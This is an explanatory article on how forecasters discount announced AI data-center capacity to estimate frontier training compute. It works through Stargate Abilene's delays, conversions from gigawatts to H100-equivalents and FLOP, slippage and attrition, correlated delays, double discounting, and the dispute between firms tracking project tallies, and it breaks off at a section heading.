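# Discounting announced AI capacity when forecasting frontier training compute

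## What is announced, and what a training forecast needs

Announced AI capacity is data-center power, or a quantity of AI chips, that a company, developer or government has said will exist, whatever the state of the project. Forecasters of AI progress use announcements to estimate how much computing power AI developers will have in a future year. Because much of what companies promise arrives late or not at all, forecasters apply a discount, or haircut, to reduce the announced figure to the amount they expect to be usable by a given date.

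The two figures can differ widely. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI hardware, surveyed the seven US sites of Stargate, the $500 billion data-center program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, in *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). In April 2026 the sites had more than 9 gigawatts (GW) of planned capacity, of which the survey estimated 0.6 GW was operating. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the institute halved the operating figure five days later, after a post by Oracle implied that less of the first site was running than Epoch AI had thought.

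### Why forecasters look at compute and at announcements

Computing power, or compute, matters to these forecasts because developers have improved their models in large part by using more of it. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Bigger machines account for most of that growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, reports that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months. Researchers also need compute for experiments to find better training methods, so a shortage would slow progress in two ways. An estimate of compute does not by itself give a date for any particular capability, but compute is the part of the forecast for which physical evidence appears years in advance.

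Those traces exist because large amounts of compute take a long time to assemble. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the wait at close to zero for a developer that rents a modest number of chips and about half a year for one that buys tens of thousands. A new data center takes one to two years, a very large one (or the power plant to feed it) two to three, and a new leading-edge chip factory four to five. A model that starts training in 2028 will therefore run mostly on hardware and in buildings that somebody committed to well before then, and many of those commitments become public as announcements. Extending the past trend without using these announcements would leave out information about which sites have power and which have not been built on yet.

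There are exceptions to the long wait. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

### The units

Announcements usually give capacity as electrical power, but a training forecast needs a number of arithmetic operations. The first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, provides examples of most of the units between the two.

Facility power is the electrical capacity of a whole data center, including cooling and losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 147 megawatts (MW) for one Abilene building, based on a comparison of six estimates that ranged from 139 to 190 MW. IT power is the part that reaches servers and network equipment, about 103 MW in the same building. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power, which is about 1.4 for this building at peak load. Operators more often quote PUE as an average over time, which tends to be lower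 (Google's was 1.09 in 2025), but the peak ratio limits how many servers a site can hold.

Companies do not consistently say whether they mean IT power or facility power. Vantage, the developer of a second Stargate site in nearby Shackelford County, reports 1.4 GW of IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW of facility power. Mistaking the larger number for IT power would overstate the site's capacity by about 40%, even before accounting for delays.

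Chips differ in speed, so forecasters add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing performance of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100e. The comparison uses peak speeds from specification sheets, and speeds on real workloads can differ. The number of H100e per megawatt also varies, because later chips do more work per watt. Abilene's full complement of chips is about 1 million H100e on 824 MW of IT power, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 3.6 million on 1,400 MW, roughly twice as much compute per megawatt.

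A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or addition. An H100 can perform about 2×10^15 of them per second at the 8-bit precision now common in training. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, was for xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do the same work.

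The compute stock, by contrast, is all the AI chips installed and usable at one moment. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Because the stock is a capacity and training compute is a total built up over weeks or months, converting one to the other requires a formula, given in the next section.

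### One project from pledge to use

In March 2025 Crusoe (2025), which builds the Abilene campus, announced that the site would grow to eight buildings and 1.2 GW. It expected to connect the first two buildings to power in the first half of 2025 and to complete the other six in mid-2026. Such an announcement establishes an intention and a date to check it against, but not necessarily much more. Some time after the White House launch of Stargate, heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported that the joint venture had not yet signed any contracts, while Oracle and OpenAI were going ahead without SoftBank.

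Land usually comes next, though at Abilene it came before the publicity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a dated history of the site, records crews clearing ground for the first two buildings on May 31, 2024. Cleared land shows where the pledged capacity would be built and that somebody has begun to spend money. That spending is small compared with what must follow. Epoch AI's cost model assigns $26 billion of the $38 billion cost of each gigawatt of IT power to servers and networking, which a builder can still decide not to buy.

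The power contract limits how much power the site can draw from the grid. At Abilene, the energy company Lancium, which prepared the campus, arranged a 1.2 GW grid connection. The International Energy Agency (IEA) cautions that data centers often request larger connections than they initially need and fill up gradually, so contracted power can exceed actual load for years. The site also needs substations to deliver that power. A 200 MW substation could serve Abilene's first two buildings, but the 1 GW substation for the rest was unfinished in January 2026 and looked complete only in late July. Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by installing gas turbines on site, but the IEA's satellite tracking suggests that only about a fifth of such US projects have started land clearing or construction.

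Permits contain details that press releases omit. Backup generators and gas turbines pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air-quality permit. The application may include the number of buildings, the generator capacity, the owner and even blueprints, as Abilene's did. However, a permit does not oblige anyone to build, and the plans in it can go out of date.

Once construction starts, satellite images can show the roofs and then the rows of cooling units. This is much stronger evidence, but work can still stop, as it did in January 2025 on the second phase of Fairwater, Microsoft's site in Wisconsin. A finished shell also needs racks, cabling and interior work, so Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a completed roof and first operation unless it has better information. Abilene's third and fourth buildings show why this allowance is needed. They looked complete from above on March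 24, 2026, and Epoch AI counted them as running until Oracle wrote on April 22 that 200 MW, the equivalent of two buildings, was operational.

An energized building may have almost no servers in it. Crusoe (2026) later said that it had energized the first two buildings in under a year, which would keep its original promise if counted from the start of construction in June 2024. But Oracle did not deliver the first server racks until June 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the first building became fully operational in late September and the second in late December. Some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others when the computing clusters come online, so accurate reports about the same building can give dates months apart.

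Chips can also arrive before there is power to run them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity to install all*).

On September 10, 2026, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that six of the eight Abilene buildings, totaling 618 MW, had "been delivered to the customer", which Epoch AI takes to mean that the chips were installed and ready. Even then, the forecaster does not know how much of the site will train models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users. In 2024, most of the R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A site's tenant can also change. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all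 of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, from its competitor xAI.

### Slippage and attrition

An announced project can fall short by arriving late (slippage) or by being cancelled, shrunk or never started (attrition). The original eight buildings at Abilene show slippage but, so far, no attrition. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of what was running.

| Date | Buildings in operation | IT power (MW) | H100e | Share of full site |
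|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late September 2025 | 1 | 103 | 127,000 | 13% |
| Late December 2025 | 2 | 206 | 255,000 | 25% |
| Late May 2026 | 4 | 412 | 509,000 | 50% |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 | 764,000 | 75% |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 100% |

Crusoe had promised all eight buildings for mid-2026. The realization rate, the share of capacity promised for a date that was running by that date, was then about 50%. Part of the shortfall arises because Crusoe promised finished buildings, while the table counts working chips. The November row is less certain than the others because Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, so Epoch AI inferred one from how long an earlier building had taken to go from a similar appearance to operation. Still, the site seems to have reached full size four or five months late. The expected date had already moved by March 2026, when Converge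 Digest's *Crusoe plans 900 MW campus in Abilene to support Microsoft workloads* gave the end of 2026 for the full 1.2 GW.

Independent trackers were also too optimistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Abilene would pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026, but four buildings at 147 MW each total 0.588 GW.

A discount is therefore meaningful only for a specific date. The right discount on Abilene was about half for a forecast of compute in July 2026, but probably close to zero for December 2026. The claim that half of all 2026 capacity is late, discussed in the section after next, is also about delay, not about how much of that capacity will eventually run.

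Capacity lost to attrition does not arrive later. Crusoe cut its planned Goodnight campus, also in Texas, from seven buildings to as few as three or four, and the others will not be built unless the company revives them. But whether capacity counts as lost can depend on whose compute is being forecast. OpenAI had planned to expand at Abilene to 2.1 GW and then decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site, where Crusoe expects to energize the first building in mid-2027. A forecast of OpenAI's compute at Abilene should exclude the expansion, but a forecast of the world's compute stock should still count it, with Microsoft as the tenant and a new date.

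Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a stalled project is delayed or abandoned. Satellite images of the paused phase at Fairwater would have looked much the same whether Microsoft meant to resume in a year or never.

### Overcounting and undercounting

A forecaster who treats pledges as compute will overcount, for the reasons above. Pledges also overlap. Crusoe was already building at Abilene when OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate (Data Center Dynamics, *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene Texas data center campus*), and the campus then became part of the Stargate total. Some pledges are conditional too, such as the Oracle–OpenAI agreement for "up to" 4.5 GW (Tom's Hardware, *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*, 2026). A forecaster must therefore remove overlaps and account for conditions before discounting the announced capacity.

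Forecasters can also undercount, because some capacity never appeared on the list. While searching an Ohio business park for a Meta data center, Epoch AI's researchers found Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about. They estimate that their database, among the most detailed in public, covers 46% of the AI compute deployed worldwide as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The rest is not all secret or unannounced, since the database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and prioritizes large ones. Sites below 100 MW are hard to find and can add up. A forecaster who sums the known sites and then discounts the total could easily end up below the true figure.

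The list of announced projects is also less complete for later years. Epoch AI includes a planned data center only after construction has started, which in practice limits most of its coverage to the next two or three years. A forecast for 2030 based on today's announcements leaves out every project that companies have yet to announce, even though a site built as quickly as Colossus could go from first plan to working chips well within the forecast period. Discounting the announced projects can't correct for this omission, so the forecaster has to add a separate allowance for unannounced ones.

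## The arithmetic from pledged gigawatts to a training run

To turn a list of pledges into training compute, a forecaster first estimates how much hardware the pledged projects will have running on a chosen date:

Expected H100e = sum over all projects of (p × s × P × h)

The forecaster then adds the chips that are already running and works out how much arithmetic one training run could do with the total:

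Training compute = H100e × L × r × F × T × u

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Probability that the project is eventually completed |
| s | Share of the project energized by the date, if it is completed |
| P | IT power of the completed project, in megawatts |
| h | H100e per megawatt of IT power |
| L | Share of all running capacity that one AI developer (a lab) controls |
| r | Share of the lab's capacity that goes to one training run while the run lasts |
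| F | Peak speed of one H100, 1.979×10^15 FLOP per second at 8-bit precision |
| T | Length of the run, in seconds |
| u | Utilization: the operations that go into training the model, as a share of what the chips could do at peak speed |

Separating p from s distinguishes attrition from slippage. A project might have an 80% chance of completion and, if it goes ahead, have half its capacity running by the forecast date. It would count for 40% of its capacity in that forecast, but for 80% in a forecast for several years later. Because an energized building may still lack chips, s also has to allow for installation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows between half a quarter and two quarters from a chip's sale to its first use.

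Electric utilities make similar calculations. Georgia Power built a Load Realization Model to forecast the probability and timing of demand from large customers. The Georgia Public Service Commission, which regulates the company, found the model highly sensitive to some input assumptions. A few big projects can also change the total substantially. According to the consultancy E3 (2025), Georgia Power's expected additions from large customers fell by 6 GW between the second and third quarters of 2025 as projects left the pipeline.

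### One gigawatt, step by step

Suppose a large cloud company pledges 1 GW of facility power and fills the site with Nvidia's GB200 chips, from the generation after the H100. The calculation below uses Epoch AI's conversion factors and assumes a 90-day training run at 30% utilization.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1 GW ÷ 1.2 | 833 MW |
| Chips | 833 MW ÷ 2,090 W | 399,000 |
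| H100e | 399,000 × 2.53 | 1.01 million |
| Peak speed | 1.01 million × 1.979×10^15 | 2.0×10^21 FLOP/s |
| Training compute | 2.0×10^21 × 7.78 million seconds × 0.30 | 4.7×10^27 FLOP |

The result, about 5×10^27 FLOP, is roughly nine times the compute of Grok 4. It assumes that the whole site works on one run.

The 1.2 is the peak PUE that Epoch AI assumes for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon; its default for other operators is 1.4. The 2,090 W is each chip's 1,833 W share of its server's power, multiplied by 1.14 to cover other IT equipment.

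The 2.53 comes from Nvidia's specification sheets. Nvidia lists 720×10^15 FLOP per second at 8-bit precision for a rack of 72 GB200 chips, or 10×10^15 per chip. That figure assumes sparsity, which lets the chip skip half the multiplications when enough of the numbers are zero. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs do not use sparsity, and without it the speed is half as high, or 5,000×10^12 per chip. For the H100, Nvidia lists 3,958×10^12 with sparsity, which is 1,979×10^12 without it. Dividing 5,000×10^12 by 1,979×10^12 gives 2.53. Correcting for sparsity on only one of the two chips would make this ratio wrong by a factor of two. Chip counts can be wrong by the same factor, because "GB200" can also mean a module that contains two of these chips.

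Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* separately arrives at nearly the same training compute per gigawatt. It considers a hypothetical 10 GW training run, starting from the power rating of a whole rack and using a PUE of 1.35. Ten gigawatts would support about 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million chips, which could perform 5×10^28 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilization. That is about 8% fewer chips per gigawatt than in the table, but the run is ten days longer, which roughly offsets the difference.

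Changing the assumptions has a larger effect. With a PUE of 1.4, the same pledge yields 4.0×10^27 FLOP. If the company meant 1 GW of IT power, it yields 5.6×10^27. When Epoch AI converts OpenAI's disclosed power into chips, it gives 90% weight to OpenAI having meant IT power and 10% to facility power. It estimates 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, or roughly a quarter either way. That estimate is for 1.9 GW that was already running, so a forecast of unbuilt capacity should have a wider interval.

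The choice of chip matters most. H100s would supply about 690 H100e per megawatt of IT power, against about 1,210 for GB200s. For its next generation, Rubin, NVIDIA says a 100 MW data center would hold 40,000 chips, each capable of 17.5×10^15 FLOP per second without sparsity, or about 3.5 million H100e per gigawatt. This is a vendor's figure for its own platform, but even if it is somewhat optimistic, half a gigawatt of Rubin chips would outperform a full gigawatt of GB200s. A forecaster who discounts the power carefully but assumes the wrong chips could easily make a larger error than the one the discount was meant to prevent. A late site might even end up with more compute than originally planned if newer chips are available by the time it opens.

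### From a site to a training run

A lab rarely has all of a site's chips, and it does not put all of its own chips into one run. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) projects a world stock of 100 million H100e at the end of 2027, gives each of the leading two or three developers 15–20% of it, and assigns about 20% of a leading developer's compute to training runs. That leaves each of them 3 to 4 million H100e for training.

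A lab chooses what share of its capacity to use for one run, so the run's compute does not have to grow with capacity. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI notes that the infrastructure buildout continued. A lab with spare capacity can therefore increase its training compute without waiting for another data center.

Published estimates of this share usually cover a year of spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's final runs at about 10% of its R&D compute spending in 2024. A run on 40% of a lab's R&D chips for 90 days uses about 10% of their annual chip-hours, and so does a run on all of them for 36 days. A forecaster who sets r to 10% and then multiplies by a 90-day run counts the run's short length twice and gets about a quarter of the correct figure.

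Ninety days is a round figure, close to the roughly 100 days that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3 and Grok 3 trained for. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It also estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, since a developer that started later could use better chips and methods. Tripling the run length to nine months would triple the compute from the same hardware.

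Utilization is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. It ranges from 17% to 55% across the runs in Epoch AI's database. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for the main phase of training and less for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating text. A run with a lot of reinforcement learning would perform fewer operations on the same chips than the 30% figure implies.

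Adding up projects before taking a lab's share also assumes that the lab can combine sites. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Epoch AI's 10 GW study concludes that 23 sites on a 4,800 km fiber network could share a run with at most 5% more training time. Developers would still prefer one large campus because it is simpler to run. A forecaster who doubts that a lab will link distant sites should limit the run to the largest campus the lab has to itself. Even that limit may be too high, because operators can divide a single site among several users and workloads, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes.

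### The same sum with discounts

In this example, three companies each pledge a 1 GW site like the one described above, and a forecaster wants to know how much of that capacity will be running in 18 months. The probabilities are invented to show the method.

| Project | Evidence so far | p | s | p × s | Expected H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finished buildings | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 767,000 |
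| B | Permits and a power contract | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 283,000 |
| C | Press release | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 30,000 |
| Total | | | | | 1,080,000 |

The pledges total 3.03 million H100e, so the overall discount is 64%. Applying 64% uniformly would give the same total but would discount A far too much and C too little, which matters if a particular lab is the tenant of one of them.

Suppose that one lab controls half of the capacity and puts 40% of its share into a single run. The run uses 216,000 H100e and performs about 1.0×10^27 FLOP over 90 days at 30% utilization. A run using three full gigawatts would have performed 1.4×10^28 FLOP, or 14 times as much. Delay and cancellation account for a factor of 2.8 in that gap, and the allocation of the chips accounts for a factor of 5.

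### Converting a delay into a discount

When capacity is growing quickly, even a short delay leaves a large shortfall on the original date. Suppose the announced schedule has capacity doubling every D months, so that capacity at month t is C(t) = C(0) × 2^(t/D). If everything arrives d months late, the capacity running at month t is what the schedule had promised for month t − d:

C(t − d) = C(t) × 2^(−d/D)

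The discount is therefore 1 − 2^(−d/D). Conversely, a discount of x is equivalent to a delay of D × log2(1/(1 − x)) months.

D depends on which capacity the forecaster is counting. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, while the capacity added worldwide each quarter has doubled about every nine months.

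| Delay | Discount if D = 7 months | Discount if D = 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9% | 7% |
| 3 months | 26% | 21% |
| 6 months | 45% | 37% |
| 12 months | 70% | 60% |

With a doubling time of seven months (D = 7), a 50% discount is equivalent to a seven-month delay. A forecaster who expects half the promised capacity on time and one who expects all of it seven months late can therefore seem to disagree more than they do, since both predict the same capacity for the original date.

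Discounting announced capacity is equivalent to delaying it only if capacity keeps growing. If the doubling time lengthens to 14 months, a 50% discount becomes a 14-month delay, and if building stops, capacity never reaches the announced level.

The formula also fails when capacity comes in large steps, as it does at single sites. Epoch AI projected in 2026 that no data center would be meaningfully larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If a data center twice that size is due on October 1, 2027, and slips by three months, a forecast of the largest site in September is unaffected, but one for November is too high by a factor of two. The formula would give a 26% discount for both months. It works better for the world total, where many projects of different sizes smooth out the steps.

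Over very short periods, the formula can produce an impossible answer. If the stock is 10 million H100e today and is scheduled to double every seven months, it should reach 12.2 million in two months. A 26% discount reduces that to 9.1 million, which is less than the amount already running.

### Additions and the stock

The calculation gives an impossible answer because it discounts chips that are already in use, when delays affect only the additions. Suppose the stock is 10 million H100e, companies plan to add 20 million within a year, and half of the additions are late. The stock at the end of the year is then 20 million instead of 30 million, so a 50% discount on additions reduces the total by one-third.

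The cut in the total equals the discount on additions multiplied by the additions' share of the planned total. That share rises with the length of the forecast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it tripled every year, new chips would make up two-thirds of the total after one year and eight-ninths after two, so a 50% discount on additions would cut the total by 33% and then by 44%. Discounting only the additions therefore gives nearly the same result as discounting the whole total when the forecast is several years ahead, but a much smaller cut when it covers only the next few months.

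Dean's forecast shows how large the error can be. It has 40 million H100e at the end of 2026 and another 60 million produced during 2027, for a total of 100 million. If half of the new chips came into use late, 70 million would be in use at the end of 2027. Applying the 50% discount to all 100 million would give 50 million, as if only 10 million of the 60 million new chips had come into use.

### Delays with a common cause

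The expected total is the sum of the projects' expected values whether or not their delays are related, but the range of likely totals depends heavily on whether they are.

Suppose there are 20 projects of 1 GW, each with a 50% chance of running on time. The expected total is 10 GW. If the projects are independent, on-time and late ones mostly offset each other, and the total has a 74% chance of falling between 8 and 12 GW. Now suppose there is a 50% chance of a transformer shortage, and each project has a 20% chance of being on time if there is a shortage and an 80% chance if there isn't. Each project still has a 50% chance overall, and the expected total is still 10 GW. But the total is now likely to be near either 4 GW or 16 GW, and it has only a 3% chance of falling between 8 and 12 GW.

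If a training run needs at least 14 GW, the chance that it can go ahead is 6% with independent projects and 46% with the shared risk. A shared risk can make extreme outcomes in either direction much more likely without changing the average.

Data centers share many such risks. Most AI chips depend on the same advanced packaging lines at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and on high-bandwidth memory from three suppliers. Dean treats packaging and memory as the two bottlenecks on world chip production. If lenders became nervous about AI, they could delay dozens of projects in the same quarter. Sites can also share a tenant. According to Epoch AI, utilities worry that a young company such as OpenAI could go bankrupt and default on its power agreements. Such a default would affect every site built for that company.

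A simulation can represent these links by drawing the shared condition once and applying it to every project. Denain and Wu do this for a different problem. In each of their 50,000 draws, they pick one utilization rate and one rental price for all the models they study, reasoning that both mostly reflect market-wide conditions. A forecaster could draw "transformer shortage" or "no shortage" in the same way. If a shortage has already begun, though, the forecaster should lower the probabilities themselves, which will reduce the expected total.

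### Discounting twice

Many published figures already include a discount, and a forecaster who applies another for the same risk will end up too low. Epoch AI's database, for example, excludes sites where construction hasn't started and sites that seem unlikely to be completed. Suppose companies have announced 100 GW, 60 GW of it passes such a filter, and 50 GW will eventually run, all of it from the filtered group. The correct discount is 50% on the announcements but only about 17% on the filtered list. Taking 50% off the filtered list would give a forecast of 30 GW, which is 20 GW too low.

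Utility forecasts can mislead in the same way. Georgia Power requires large customers to make financial commitments and show that their infrastructure is ready to stay in its pipeline, and it then adjusts the forecast for risk. A realization rate calculated from raw power requests does not apply to that adjusted forecast.

The same double-counting can occur without a filtered list. A forecast that extrapolates the growth of operating capacity already includes the usual delays, since past projects ran late too. Shortages of power and chips can also be double-counted. A site needs both, so the scarcer one limits how much it can run. If a site has power for 70% of its planned chips and has received 80% of them, it can run 70%. Multiplying the two figures gives 56%, which is too low because the site has enough chips to use all its power.

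A further discount is justified when the existing one is too small. In November 2025, staff of the Georgia Public Service Commission (2025) testified that demand was still significantly below the forecasts of Georgia Power's model, even though the model already weights projects by probability. Epoch AI expects its dates for the largest sites to be accurate to within three months about 80% of the time, and considers delays to future sites more likely than early completion. If those sites ran two months late on average, a further discount of about 18% would be appropriate, assuming a seven-month doubling time.

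## Tallies of announced projects

Several research firms list announced data centers and record which are under construction. The most widely quoted discount comes from Sightline Climate, a market-intelligence company that renamed itself Currence in 2026. Its *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), published in February, covers 777 projects of more than 50 MW announced since 2024, with a combined capacity of 190 GW. About 140 of them, totaling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026, but only about 5 GW of that was under construction. The other 11 GW had made no visible progress, although a large data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Wang concluded that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 would probably be late.

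That forecast is more optimistic than one based on the construction count. If only the 5 GW under construction in February opened by December, 69% of the capacity would be late. For the shortfall to be 30–50%, another 3 to 6 GW would have to come from projects with no visible construction ten months before the deadline. Either some developers would have to build much faster than usual, or some construction was left out of the count.

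Even with the larger shortfall, 2026 would be a record year for new capacity. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, Sightline Climate counted nearly 6 GW of new capacity worldwide in 2025, itself a record. Half of 16 GW would be 8 GW, about a third more.

### Projects, gigawatts and compute

Wang based the forecast partly on the record for 2025. Sightline Climate (2026) wrote that 26% of expected capacity was late and that another 10% of projects had pushed back their opening dates. Latitude Media gives the 26% as a share of 110 projects rather than of capacity.

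The difference could be large, because a few projects hold much of the capacity. In Wang's list, sites that generate some or all of their own power make up less than 10% of projects but nearly half of the gigawatts. If only those sites were late, fewer than one project in ten would be delayed, but almost half of the capacity would be missing.

The share of gigawatts delayed can also differ from the share of compute delayed, because chips differ in compute per megawatt. Suppose two sites each have 100 MW of IT power, one for H100s and one for GB200s. At the 690 and 1,210 H100e per megawatt calculated in the previous section, a delay to the GB200 site would hold back half of the power but 64% of the compute. Some of the listed data centers may also do little AI work.

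How much delays affect a particular lab depends on who is building for it. Wang told Latitude Media that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer developers, so a lab that rents from an experienced developer may lose less than the average. But the measured average depends on which companies publish their schedules. The developer QTS lists the status of its projects on its website, so Sightline Climate could see that about a quarter of QTS's nearly 5 GW pipeline was still under construction after its promised date. Amazon, Meta, Vantage and the Stargate partners do not share their timelines, so an outsider could easily miss a delay at their sites.

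A year-end count also leaves out the length of each delay. A project that slips from December to January counts the same as one that slips by two years.

### From "delayed" to "cancelled"

Wang forecast late openings, but the outlook's headline, "half of 2026 pipeline may not materialize", could be read to mean that those projects might never be built. Hiar (2026) wrote in *Data center construction delays grow*, published the same day, that about a third of the data centers due in 2026 would be delayed "or may never be built at all".

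*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces the later, most widely spread version to an April 1 Bloomberg article that used Sightline Climate's data and discussed US dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Within days, other outlets ran headlines about cancellation. Despite its title, KSST Radio's *Half of Planned U.S. Data Centers for 2026 Delayed or Canceled* (2026) opens by reporting only that about half of the facilities would miss their schedule. By October, the headline of KRDO's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026) referred to nearly half of "all planned projects", without limiting the claim to 2026. The lower end of Wang's range had also been dropped, and a forecast about gigawatts had become a statement about projects.

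Sightline Climate had recorded only nine cancellations in February, just over 1% of its list. The true number of abandoned projects is probably higher, since developers have little reason to announce a failure. Wang told Hiar that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a development has been abandoned.

Other counts suggest that cancellations are rising from a low base. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) cites a tally by the publication Heatmap of US projects cancelled because of local opposition: two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. According to Fortune (2026), the research firm Data Center Watch found at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion "delayed or cancelled" in the first quarter of 2026. A forecaster can't use that total directly, because it combines delays with cancellations and gives the projects' size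 in dollars instead of gigawatts.

### The dispute over the denominator

Knuhtsen and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own forecasts of data-center capacity. They argue that Sightline Climate applied its percentage to the wrong list, one that consists mainly of large, publicized projects, many from inexperienced developers, and misses much of what the biggest cloud companies (the hyperscalers) build for themselves. They say the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction.

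SemiAnalysis also objects to calling a project late if it never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. Some developers announce a site before they have financing, a grid study or equipment orders. SemiAnalysis expects most of these projects to open in 2028 or later, so its forecast does not change if they fail to open in 2026. Some public estimates list all 1.2 GW of a Texas campus as due in 2026, although its developer had planned only 50 MW for that year.

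As evidence, Knuhtsen and colleagues report that over six months their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for the hyperscalers' own sites and by less than 5% for data centers that rent space to others. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because an inaccurate forecast can also be stable.

Figures from Goldman Sachs better support the complaint about coverage. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) uses facility-level data from the company Aterio, which draws on permits, official announcements and satellite images. Goldman Sachs counted 8.5 GW of additions in the United States in 2025, more than the nearly 6 GW that Sightline Climate counted worldwide. For 2026, Goldman Sachs expected almost 14 GW of US additions after allowing for delays, while Sightline Climate's US list contained only about 12 GW before any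 discount. Halving that list would give 6 GW, less than the 8.5 GW Goldman Sachs counted for 2025.

Part of the gap comes from the list's rules. Sightline Climate excludes data centers of 50 MW or less and projects announced before 2024. The date cutoff may also favor optimistic schedules, since any listed project due in 2025 was scheduled to open less than two years after it was announced. Projects announced earlier with more time to build would be missing.

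According to GlobeSt (2026), the commercial real-estate firm JLL found more than 35 GW under construction across North America, far more than Sightline Climate's 5 GW. JLL's total includes buildings due in later years, so the two figures do not directly conflict. But even if only a third of JLL's total were due in 2026, that third would be more than twice Sightline Climate's figure.

Both firms consider most of the 11 GW without visible construction unlikely to open in 2026, but they disagree about whether that capacity belongs in the denominator. It does for a forecaster who starts from press releases, and a discount of 30–50% may even be too small. But applying the same discount to a list of sites that already have permits, power and equipment on order would remove the speculative projects a second time.

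Both firms also sell data on these projects. Zou and Taylor, who founded Currence, write in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* that it works with energy companies, utilities, developers, banks and investors. These customers have more reason to pay for project data if announcements are unreliable. SemiAnalysis sells a competing database to technology companies and investors, and benefits if they distrust other trackers.

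Currence does not appear to have replied in public. In late July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the company's outlook with the same figures as in February, 777 projects with 16 GW due and 5 GW under construction, so it adds no evidence about how 2026 was going.

### Realization rates from one list

Goldman Sachs also compares scheduled and actual openings on a broader list, which is what Sightline Climate's critics ask for. Historically, about 72% of the data centers scheduled to open within the following four quarters opened on time. Its analysts expect lower rates in the current boom, about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year and about 50% over the next two years. They cite shortages of labor and equipment, and developers who apply in several regions but build only at the best site.

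These are probably the most useful general rates among the tallies, because the same facilities appear in the numerator and the denominator. However, the 72% is a share of data centers, while the two forecasts are shares of capacity. The rates also count delays and cancellations together, so we can't tell from them how much of the missing capacity will arrive later. They cover all US data centers, and AI campuses may do better or worse.

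Forecasters can also easily apply the discount twice. Goldman Sachs describes additions of 13.6 GW in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027 as "scheduled", but the 2026 figure seems to include the discount already. It nearly matches the sum of the 2.2 GW that Goldman reports for the first quarter and the 11.5 GW that it forecasts for the rest of the year after adjusting for delays. Taking 60% of the 2026 figure would give about 8 GW, slightly less than the country added in 2025. If the 60% rate applies to the last three quarters, the original schedule for 2026 was closer to 21 GW.

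The 2.2 GW is one of the few public figures for capacity opened so far in 2026. To meet the forecast, developers would have to open an average of 3.8 GW in each remaining quarter, about 75% more than in the first. Goldman Sachs thinks the forecast could be wrong in either direction. It could be too low if projects not yet on the list open, or if heavy spending shortens construction to as little as a year.

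### The Oxford–Marex ratios

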